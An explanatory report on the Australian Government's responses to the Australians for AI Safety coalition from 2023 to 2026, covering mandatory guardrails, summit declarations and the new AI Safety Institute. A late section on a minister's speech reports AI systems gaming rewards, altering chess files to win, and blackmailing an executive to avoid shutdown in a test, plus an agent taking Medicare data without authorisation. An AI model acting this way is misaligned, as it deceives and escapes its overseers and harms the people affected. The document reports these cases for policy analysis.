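# How the Australian Government responded to Australians for AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

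## What Australians for AI Safety asked the government to do

Australians for AI Safety is a coalition of experts and members of the public that has published open letters to the Australian Government since July 2023. Its members want the government to treat catastrophic risk from AI as a policy problem. A risk is catastrophic when it could cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI, and existential when humanity's survival or future is at stake. The government has since opened an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. In July 2026 it also announced binding national standards for AI and a regulator, but as of early December 2026 the standards are not law and the regulator does not exist.

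The charity Good Ancestors coordinates the letters, and its chief executive, Greg Sadler, speaks for the coalition. Sadler previously spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on counter-terrorism, cyber security and the COVID-19 response. Good Ancestors puts about 80% of its effort into AI safety. Its staff call meetings with ministers and officials the "inside game" and media work and alliances the "outside game". Open letters are mostly part of the outside game. Part of the charity's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that recommended two grants totalling $582,000 over two years for its advocacy on catastrophic risks.

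The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) coordinates federal work on safe and responsible AI. Ed Husic was its minister until 12 May 2025. Senator Tim Ayres then took over the industry portfolio, with Andrew Charlton as assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy.

### The 2023 letter

The coalition first appeared during a government consultation. On 1 June 2023 Husic released a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on gaps in existing law and ways to fill them. According to *Mind the Gap* (2023), by the law firm Cornwalls, the paper had 20 questions, with answers due by 26 July. Husic called the task "a balancing act" and promised "appropriate safeguards" in the launch media release, *Safe and responsible AI*.

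That same week, leading AI scientists had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A breakfast television host read it to the minister on the day of the launch. In *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic did not address extinction in his reply and talked about automated decisions and Robodebt, the government scheme that had wrongly billed welfare recipients for debts.

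The coalition published its letter to Husic on Friday 21 July 2023 (Mulheron, 2023). The signatories asked the minister to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address these uncertain risks alongside the known ones, work with the global community on international governance, and support research into AI safety (*Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, 2023). In its press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the coalition specified that global agreements should take account of longer-term risks and that safety research in Australian universities should receive more support.

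In its release, the coalition did not say how many signatories it had, describing them only as "a range of individuals and organisations". One signatory was Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, who wanted regulation to require AI companies to be transparent.

Sadler complained that the United Nations had recognised catastrophic or existential risks but the Australian Government would not. According to the coalition, Husic had dismissed such talk as "darkly negative". The claim about the UN rests on a speech of 12 June 2023 in which Secretary-General António Guterres cited the scientists' warnings and said the world must take them seriously, which is weaker than a finding by the UN as an institution. The claim about Australia has better support because people outside the coalition noticed the same gap. The Gradient Institute, which does AI research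 and audits AI systems, told the industry department that its proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Good Ancestors also tried to get more people to respond to the consultation. It ran workshops on writing submissions with organisers from the AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways money and careers can do the most good. About 50 people had attended by the time the letter came out, and about 70% of those who gave feedback thought they probably would not have made a submission otherwise.

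### From acknowledgement to institutions

A minister could have met most of the 2023 requests with a speech and a modest research grant, but the next round was harder to satisfy that way. In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee to inquire into the adoption of AI, and more than 40 Australian experts made a joint submission through the coalition calling for an AI Safety Institute. The charity Good Ancestors also made its own submission. *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists three jobs for such an institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research on the safety of frontier AI, and working with its counterparts overseas. Good Ancestors also asked for compulsory safety screening of synthetic DNA, which more than 125 people called for again in the *Open letter to Minister Collins* (2026).

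Sadler told the committee on 16 August 2024 that the National AI Centre worked on getting businesses to adopt AI, a goal that could compete with safety. He wanted a separate institute "on the UK model" for the risks of next-generation systems. In *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the coalition quoted a Microsoft executive, Lee Hickin, who saw value in Australia joining the network of institutes then forming. David Pocock, an independent senator on the inquiry, took up the request in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), recommending that the government fund a "national AI safety centre" in the next federal budget. These were one senator's comments, and the coalition later noted that neither major party had taken a position.

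On 24 March 2025, weeks before a federal election, the coalition published a second open letter, addressed to whoever formed the next government. *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), its press release, set out two demands. The first was an AI Safety Institute, which the coalition said Australia needed to create to meet commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second was an Australian AI Act, a single law to impose mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. "Guardrails" is the government's word for safety practices such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The coalition quoted supporters including the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors in safety.

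The argument for acting had also changed. The signatories now compared AI with aviation, saying that people fly because they trust the safety system, and that Australians were slow to adopt AI because nobody had built one for it. Two months earlier, Good Ancestors had made the economic case to Treasury in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, which put the possible value of AI adoption at between $45 billion and $600 billion a year by 2030. That range is too wide to show much more than that the sum could be large. The 2023 signatories had also told Husic that Australia would realise the economic potential of AI only if it made the systems ethical, but the economic argument became much more prominent in 2025.

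Several things probably pushed the coalition towards asking for named institutions. The government had already partly granted the first request of 2023 by publishing a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails in September 2024. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* records that the proposals paper acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm and discussed loss of control. The Seoul commitments gave campaigners a promise to quote back at ministers. The organisers also picked requests that they thought Australian politics could deliver. Finally, outsiders can check whether an institute has staff and a budget, or whether Parliament has passed an Act, but they cannot check in the same way whether a government takes a risk seriously.

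The change was more in emphasis than in belief, though. Kyriacos, a signatory who later ran AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, wrote that the coalition had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)" in its early period. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors says its 2023 submission asked for an Australian AI lab to assess models and build safe ones. So the wish for a public body was there from the start, but it was not among the four headline requests.

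### The scorecard and the new ministers

For the election campaign, Australians for AI Safety built a scorecard around two yes-or-no policies. In *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its release of 30 April, the coalition defined both more tightly than before. It wanted the institute to be well funded, independent, and able to test frontier models, research risks and advise government. It wanted the Act to place mandatory guardrails and clear liability on the developers and deployers of high-risk and general-purpose AI. The coalition then marked parties and candidates on their stated positions, and published the major parties' replies along with experts' evaluations of them.

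| Party or candidate | Position on the two policies |
|---|---|
| Greens, Animal Justice Party, Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia, Trumpet of Patriots | Full support for both |
| Senator David Pocock and other independents | Endorsed both |
| Labor | Question mark |
| Liberal and National parties | Question mark |
| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed; called them "government schemes" |

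The Liberal–National opposition replied, accusing the Labor government of having "completely failed to take decisive action" and complaining of roundtables, reports and advisory bodies. It gave no clear position on either policy, so the scorecard shows a question mark. Australians for AI Safety quoted no reply from Labor in the release. A scorecard records what parties were willing to put in writing before a vote, and it favours small parties, which can endorse a policy without having to fund it. This one was most useful after Labor won the election, because it recorded that the party that would have to act had no clear position on either demand.

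On 14 May 2025, Ayres's first day as industry minister, the coalition delivered him the letter, which by then had hundreds of signatories, and said it was sending a copy to Charlton. *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) presented both demands as work left unfinished from Husic's time. It also referred the ministers to a Good Ancestors white paper with further suggestions, including hosting the next international AI summit in Australia and revising the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the non-binding guidance for organisations that the government had published in September 2024. These suggestions were the charity's own, and the letter's signatories had not put their names to them.

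### The University of Queensland survey

The coalition repeatedly told ministers that the public supported its position, and its main evidence was the Survey Assessing Risks from AI. Researchers from the University of Queensland and Ready Research questioned 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. They recruited from a research panel with quotas for gender, age and state, then used census data to weight the answers to match the Australian population.

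*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported that 80% of respondents believed preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war. It also reported that 86% wanted a new government body for AI like the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines, and that two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development. When asked to choose three priorities for the government from a list, respondents most often chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

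The question's wording matters when interpreting the 80% figure. The question seems to have followed the scientists' 2023 statement, which is about extinction, and "catastrophic" looks like the researchers' loose paraphrase. With either wording, the question places AI alongside two dangers that almost nobody dismisses and doesn't ask respondents to give anything up. The coalition also overstated one result. Its release on the Senate hearing said that "most respondents" chose preventing catastrophe as the government's focus, but Noetel and colleagues reported only the ranking, and an option can rank first in a pick-three question without a majority choosing it.

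The survey was also not wholly independent of the campaign. One of the researchers, Alexander Saeri, was a contact for Good Ancestors at the time of the 2023 letter, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the work. These ties are a reason to compare the results with polls by organisations that had no stake in the letters, though they don't make the results wrong. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a more divided public in 2024, when 52% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 45% thought the opposite. By 2026 the split was 64% to 34%. Roy Morgan (2025) found that one in four Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. That seems to show less concern than the Queensland result, though the two questions differed in time span and wording.

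A later round of the Queensland survey, with 933 respondents, partly addresses the objection about trade-offs. Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 72% wanted the government to prioritise managing risks over driving innovation. When respondents had to choose which worried them more, 74% chose too little regulation and 26% chose too much.

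Together, the polls are decent evidence that a government would meet little public resistance if it regulated AI. They cannot show that the risks are real, and they give little indication of how many people would change their vote over AI. They also only loosely match what the coalition wanted in 2025. The Queensland respondents backed a regulator, but the coalition did not mention one when it defined its two demands that April.

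### The demands

Leaving aside the extra suggestions in Good Ancestors' own papers, the coalition's requests from 2023 to 2025 come to six:

1. Recognise that AI poses catastrophic and existential risks (2023).
2. Address those risks, uncertain as they are, alongside the known harms of AI (2023).
3. Work with other countries on international governance that takes account of longer-term risks (2023).
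4. Support research into AI safety, including in Australian universities (2023).
5. Create an AI Safety Institute that is independent, well funded and able to test frontier models (2024 and 2025).
6. Pass an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails and clear liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI (2025).

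## The guardrails proposed in 2024 and dropped in 2025

### The interim response of January 2024

The government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and another 345 people had attended virtual town halls. The main finding of *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) was that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent AI harms before they occurred.

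Almost everyone who wrote in wanted the government to act, but they disagreed about how. Industry groups preferred amendments to existing laws, or guidance from regulators on how those laws applied. Consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The disagreement was still unresolved when the government dropped the guardrails almost two years later.

At this stage the government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, but it did not promise a law. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary safety standard with industry, the industry department would talk to companies about labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. Husic said Australians "want to see the risks identified and tackled" (iTnews, *Gov considers mandatory guardrails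 for AI*).

Six months earlier the coalition had asked him to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, and to address them alongside the known ones. The government nearly met the first request. It listed frontier models among the risks that existing rules did not sufficiently address, and promised to support global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". That phrase is vaguer than "existential", though a substantial risk to humanity would presumably be catastrophic.

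The government did less in response to the second request. It mentioned risks to humanity alongside near-term risks to individuals, but in a principle about being a trusted international partner. Its domestic steps were mostly about high-risk uses of AI. It promised to consider specific obligations for frontier models and to work with other countries on testing, because overseas companies were developing these models and Australians were building them into their own products.

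### The voluntary standard

On 5 September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released a voluntary standard and a proposal for binding rules. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) is guidance for "all Australian organisations". Under its ten guardrails, an organisation makes someone responsible for its use of AI, manages the risks, looks after its data, tests its systems and ensures a human can intervene. It also tells people when AI is making decisions about them, gives them a way to challenge the results, shares information with its suppliers and customers, keeps records, and consults the people affected.

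The department wrote the first version mainly for deployers, its term for organisations that supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Most Australian businesses involved with AI are deployers, and the department had heard that they most needed help. The guardrails also applied to developers, but the department left the more complex guidance for developers to the next version.

The government also intended the voluntary standard to help organisations prepare for a future law. Its first nine guardrails closely match the mandatory ones the department was proposing. The tenth voluntary guardrail is about consulting stakeholders, while the tenth mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that an organisation has complied with the other nine.

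### The proposals paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the binding version in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper with the same title as the 2023 discussion paper. The temporary expert group helped develop it. According to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), the group included three professors from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, and Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute. The institute had complained in 2023 that the government was not addressing frontier models.

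In its proposals paper, the department gave the "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as one reason for preventive rules. It compared AI with food safety, pharmaceuticals and climate change, where governments have acted on serious dangers before the science was certain. It also described growing concern about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, but considered the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI unclear because so few people had researched them.

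The department proposed two ways for AI to count as high-risk. The first depended on how an organisation used it. The organisation would consider possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then consider how severe and widespread that harm might be. Software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll details from attendance records probably would not. The EU and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses, but the department leaned towards principles because a list can include harmless uses.

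A test based on use does not work well for a general-purpose model, which people can adapt to purposes its developer never considered. The department worried that by the time a risk became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, but asked whether a narrower definition of high-risk models would be better, such as one based on a training computation threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

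Good Ancestors supported meaningful obligations for frontier developers but argued that one set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would over-regulate some, under-regulate others, or do both. This seems right, because a frontier model and a small model that a university adapts for its students would both have been high-risk by definition, and the department had yet to work out how the obligations for each should differ.

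The consultation lasted only four weeks. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. Good Ancestors made its own submission but had no time to coordinate the views of the wider coalition. The coalition therefore had no joint position on the details when the government was closer to the coalition's goals than ever before.

### What a frontier developer abroad would have had to do

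Suppose that a company in California trains a frontier model and sells access to it in Australia, where a bank uses it to answer customers' questions. Under the proposals paper, most of the company's work would have come before release:

- It would have to identify and manage the foreseeable risks across all the uses its customers might make of the model.
- It would have to run adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous capabilities.
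- It would have to disclose the sources of its training data.
- If the model was large, state-of-the-art and potentially dangerous, it would have to report the training run to the Australian Government.
- It would have to complete a conformity assessment, and repeat it periodically afterwards.

After release, the company would monitor the model, explain its capabilities and limits to the bank, and keep technical records for the authorities. The bank would watch for new risks and report serious failures to the company.

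The proposed duties had weak points. The department had not decided who would carry out conformity assessments, and one possibility was that developers would assess themselves. It also did not set a level of danger at which a model had to stay off the market, although it expected a developer who found severe risks to reconsider deployment.

The voluntary standard would not have required the same company to do anything. The bank could use the standard's procurement advice to write some of the guardrails into its contract, and might get better documentation that way. But one Australian customer probably could not make a frontier developer test whether its model helps people build biological weapons.

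How much of this would have bound the company also depended on the law that the government chose. The department offered three options:

| Option | How the guardrails would become law | Who would enforce them | Main drawbacks, according to the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Agencies add them to existing laws, one area at a time | Existing regulators | Slow, with gaps and inconsistencies between sectors |
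| Framework law | A new law defines them, and Parliament amends other laws to refer to it | Existing regulators | Limited to the scope and powers of existing laws |
| Australian AI Act | A new law imposes them directly across the economy | An independent AI regulator, either new or an existing one with wider powers | Possible overlap with other laws, and the time and money needed to set up the regulator |

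Only the Act would clearly have applied to the company in California. Many existing laws place duties on businesses that use AI in their products but not on those that develop it, and the first two options would have had the same limit. An Act would still have needed a way to enforce penalties against a foreign company, which the department left for later. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended the Act, and the coalition made it one of its two demands the following March.

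### How the government dropped the guardrails

The Senate committee on adopting AI, which had a Labor chair, also preferred the Act. In its final report of November 2024, it made 13 recommendations. The first three were to pass a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, to define "high-risk" with principles and a list of examples, and to put general-purpose models on that list. The Labor government had its own department's proposal and the committee's endorsement, but it introduced no bill before the May 2025 election, after which Husic left the portfolio.

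The international setting had changed too. The department had drawn on Canada's AI bill for much of its design and had cited a US executive order in support of reporting training runs. In January 2025 the Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and President Trump revoked the order. The EU's AI Act remained, but it was now harder to argue that Australia would only be keeping up with similar countries.

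In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended that the government pause its work on mandatory guardrails until regulators had reviewed existing laws for gaps. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and warned that poorly designed regulation could hold back adoption and investment. The commission reasoned that many harms from AI are familiar ones that existing laws already cover to some extent. If the reviews found gaps, it wanted the government to try to fill them with rules that apply to any technology, and to write rules specific to AI only as a last resort.

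This is a sensible order of work for a problem like a biased hiring tool, because discrimination law exists and a regulator can check whether it covers the case. The argument is much weaker for frontier models, because few Australian rules deal with how a company trains a model. If each regulator reviews only its own laws, the largest gap, which the industry department had described a year earlier, may be no regulator's responsibility.

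Online safety is a good example of what a sector regulator can do without an AI Act. Since March 2024 an enforceable code has required search engines to take steps to stop their AI features from returning child sexual abuse material. In June 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, registered a standard with similar duties for some generative AI services. The commissioner can enforce both, but they concern illegal and restricted content and cannot be used to check whether a developer can keep control of its model.

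The commission and the coalition also disagreed about what slows AI adoption. The commission worried that regulation would slow it, while the signatories of the 2025 letter blamed a lack of trust. In 2024 the industry department had agreed with the signatories, writing that guardrails would support innovation and increase adoption. Both views are plausible. Surveys can show that trust is low, but not whether a particular law would raise it enough to justify the cost of complying.

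The government then moved towards the commission's position. On 21 October 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, a simpler successor to the voluntary standard that was also voluntary and had six practices instead of ten guardrails. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December, included neither mandatory guardrails nor an AI Act. It relied on existing laws and sector regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. Ministers had not introduced a bill for the guardrails, so they dropped them without a vote in Parliament.

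The Australian Government (2026) later defended this approach by saying that Australia already had strong protections against many of the risks and could adapt them as the technology changed. The approach also suited industry, which had asked for much the same thing in 2023. Businesses and regulators already knew the existing laws, and a company working in one sector was less likely to face overlapping duties from two regulators. The government's 2024–25 Budget had already included $4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws, with reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. The health review reported in July 2025.

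The plan meant that one of the coalition's two demands had failed. The coalition wanted an Act to cover the developers that sector laws most often miss, so its case did not depend on existing laws being useless.

### The response to the Senate committee

The government's formal response to the Senate committee is dated March 2026, 16 months after the committee's final report. The government grouped the recommendations into seven themes and did not say individually which ones it accepted. In response to the call for a dedicated law, it said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It added that the AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. It did not explain why it had set aside the mandatory guardrails, although the committee had endorsed the most ambitious version of them.

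Most of the safety measures it listed addressed particular harms. The government had amended the criminal law in 2024 to make clear that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover AI-generated images. It had promised a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms, and it was updating privacy law. These measures matter to the people they protect, but they have little to do with the catastrophic risks in the 2023 letter. The government relied on existing laws for about four more months, until it announced binding standards in July.

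Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a submission to the inquiry and was disappointed with the result. He argued in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government had ignored the two most important kinds of risk. One was misuse, because more people become able to create a dangerous pathogen or attack critical infrastructure as models improve, and especially as developers release powerful ones for anyone to download. The other was loss of control, which Jay thought could become a danger within two to five years as AI models learn to evade human oversight. He pointed out that a government responding to a report on adopting nuclear energy would certainly discuss physical safety.

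Jay overstated the case on misuse. The government wrote that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks", and that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. It also mentioned work on critical infrastructure and preparations for an AI-related crisis. Still, these points take up only a few lines in a long list, and the government did not explain what the group would produce or when.

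The government's response included a part on AI safety but did not mention loss of control, which its own industry department had discussed in the proposals paper 18 months earlier. In the government's defence, the senators had asked about the adoption of AI, and most of their recommendations concerned matters such as work, copyright and automated decisions.

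## International declarations and the Australian AI Safety Institute

### The Bletchley and Seoul declarations

Ministers had been more direct about loss of control in declarations they signed overseas. In November 2023, less than four months after the coalition's first letter, Australia, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in the UK. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and Ed Husic represented Australia, according to Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*.

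In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction or use the word "existential". They promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, which each country could choose for itself.

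This met much of the coalition's first request. The letter probably had little influence, though, because the United States, China and 25 other countries agreed to the same wording.

At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, with an attached statement of intent on AI safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. Australia signed all three texts, which appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

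The ministers' statement was the most specific about the dangers. The ministers agreed that severe risks could come from models that help people build chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries. The mandatory guardrails would have been such a framework, but the wording is broad enough that a government relying on existing laws could also claim to have one.

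### Whether Australia had promised an institute

In 2025 the coalition argued that Australia had committed to an AI Safety Institute at Seoul and was alone in failing to deliver one. The texts do not support the first part of this claim, because a country could keep to all of them without an institute of its own. In the declaration, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". They do not promise to create an institute, and a research programme would count just as well. In the statement of intent, they commend the work of creating these bodies and share an "ambition" to develop an international network. The ministers planned to cooperate through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions".

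Australia was already cooperating in this way before the government announced an institute. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australian researchers helped the network test how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Some of them came from Data61, part of the national science agency, CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia also contributed to a joint test of AI agents that covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, which the department described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

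The claim that Australia was alone is also doubtful. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Declaration too, and neither is listed among the countries whose institutes or government offices ran the language test, though both could rely on the EU's office. The coalition would have had a stronger case if it had compared Australia with the other participants in that test, which all had an institute or an office with a government mandate.

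The coalition had overstated what Australia signed, but ministers eventually agreed that Australia had promised an institute. When they announced it, Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" at Seoul, and Ayres, in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, told reporters much the same. Australian officials may have made promises at the summit that went beyond the published texts. It also suited ministers to present new spending as a promise kept.

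### The institute's design and budget

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before they published the National AI Plan. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said it would assess new AI capabilities, share information across government, advise on where laws needed updating and publish research. It would operate from Ayres's department.

The ministers also promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot enforce the law itself. It can tell a regulator that a model appears dangerous, and the regulator can then use its existing powers. If no law covers the problem, the institute can advise the government to change the law.

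Charlton preferred an institute to new rules because, he said, any rules the government made that day would be out of date within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into an Act, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test their models before release, because the government could update the tests without changing the duty.

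The mid-year budget update set aside $29.8 million over four years. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* to the update gives the annual amounts:

| Financial year | Funding (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3.6 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | 7.9 |

For comparison, the same update gave the departments that run Parliament an extra $30.2 million over the same four years. The institute's funding falls by about a quarter after 2026–27, when a new testing team might be expected to grow. But the funding is ongoing, so the institute does not have to justify its existence again when the first four years end.

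### The first months of work

Ayres had expected the institute to be running "early in 2026". The industry department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described it as "currently being established" on 25 May. In July, Charlton told an AI safety forum in Sydney that the institute had begun testing models in its first month of operations. It therefore probably opened around mid-year, some months late.

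The general manager is Kate Conroy, whom the government appointed in May, according to Shepparton News. Charlton said in the speech *AI Safety Forum* that Paul Salmon would start that month as the institute's safety science research lead, and that other staff had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. The coalition had quoted Salmon as a supporter when it published its 2025 letter. Charlton did not say how many people the institute employed.

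Because of its late start, the Australian institute was not yet open when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. Three weeks later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, told Australian organisations what independent testers had learned about such models. It relied on the UK institute's assessment of Mythos, which was the first independent one. Even if the Australian institute had been open, it might not have been able to test the model, but it could have helped other agencies interpret the results.

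Australia signed agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes in May. Charlton said these would give the Australian institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks. Such access is probably the quickest way for a small institute to become useful, although it will depend on what its partners choose to share.

The government's agreement with Anthropic is weaker than its publicity suggested. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that Anthropic would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) refers only to "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety bodies, including the institute. It contains no promise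 of access to unreleased models, and the parties did not intend it to have legal effect. Anthropic may well do what it told the press, but Australia could not use the agreement to enforce it. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* page refers to agreements with frontier "labs", in the plural, but does not name them.

Charlton claimed that the institute was "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and was already testing the world's most capable models. He did not name a model or developer, give any results, or say whether testers had seen the models before release. Six ministers, including Rowland and Wells, also announced in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that safety testing had begun. There is little reason to doubt that some testing was under way, but outsiders could not judge from these statements how thorough it was.

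The AI Safety Institute worked with the Gradient Institute to research what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where the roads can jam even when every driver follows the rules. One agent might also pass a mistake or malicious instruction to others, which could spread it through a network that no single company can see or control. The two institutes had finished the project by the time of the ministers' joint release.

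With support from the institute and its UK partners, CSIRO leads a second project on how people can oversee very capable AI systems and check that the systems do what their developers intend. Charlton expected results later in 2026. The research is close to the coalition's deepest concern, because people find it harder to oversee a system as it gets better at tasks they cannot easily check.

Both projects count as support for AI safety research, which the coalition had requested in 2023. But the coalition had mentioned universities, and neither CSIRO nor the Gradient Institute is a university. In its agreement with the government, Anthropic said it would "explore opportunities" to work with Australian academics on safety research, which is a less reliable form of support than a grant.

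### What Charlton conceded about deceptive models

In his July speech, Charlton said the defining question of AI safety was whether humans remain in control of what AI does. The government had not mentioned loss of control in its reply to the Senate committee four months earlier. Charlton also said AI systems were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and gave three examples.

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it with points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit targets because this scored more than finishing the race. In a later experiment, researchers asked advanced models to beat a powerful chess program. One model that was losing reasoned that it had to win but "not necessarily to win fairly", then altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In a simulation, an AI agent managing a company's email learned that an executive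 planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 96% of trials, it chose to blackmail the executive.

These examples are evidence that capable models can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not want, sometimes by deception. They give little idea of how often this happens in ordinary use, particularly the blackmail test, which researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. Charlton acknowledged this and said nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. He was reassured that testers were finding these problems first.

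That comfort was partly misplaced, because an AI agent had already shown unwanted behaviour outside a laboratory, though not blackmail, before Charlton spoke. In *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, McGuirk (2026) reported that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had taken information without authorisation from a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

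Charlton also accepted much of the reasoning behind the coalition's second request, to address uncertain risks alongside known ones. He argued that governments must respond to frontier risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", because it may be too late by the time the evidence is undeniable. He described everyday harms and frontier risks as two "horizons" and said neither should crowd out the other. He mentioned AI helping terrorists and other non-state groups with biological threats, and called misalignment a potential public safety issue. He did not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential".

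He was less convincing on what should follow. Like the signatories of the 2025 letter, he compared AI with aviation, saying that aircraft need airworthiness certificates and that unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure. Yet in the same speech he defended the government's reliance on existing regulators, none of which certifies frontier models. The institute could not withhold certification either, though it could advise that a model was unsafe.

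### Funding, independence and access

Critics thought the institute was too small. ADM+S reported that participants at the July forum strongly supported a significantly higher budget. It compared the Australian funding with about $460 million for the UK institute in a 2025 spending review, $11 million a year for Singapore's institute and $50 million over five years for Canada's, all in Australian dollars. The UK figure is about 15 times Australia's four-year total. The comparison with Singapore and Canada is more telling because their institutes are also modest but have larger annual budgets than Australia's average of about $7.5 million.

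Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, which appears to be by the independent MP Kate Chaney, argues for spending up to $100 million a year. The case is largely economic, that a small share of the federal budget could make Australia a leader in a growing industry. Chaney is sympathetic to the wider campaign and signed the coalition's May 2026 letter on synthetic DNA.

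Whether the institute needs that much depends on its job. With about $8 million a year, it can probably do useful research on a few neglected problems and help regulators understand tests run by others. It would struggle to evaluate every major model thoroughly itself, especially because it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Before the budget update, Ayres promised that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly", but he did not define the job closely enough for anyone to check whether it was.

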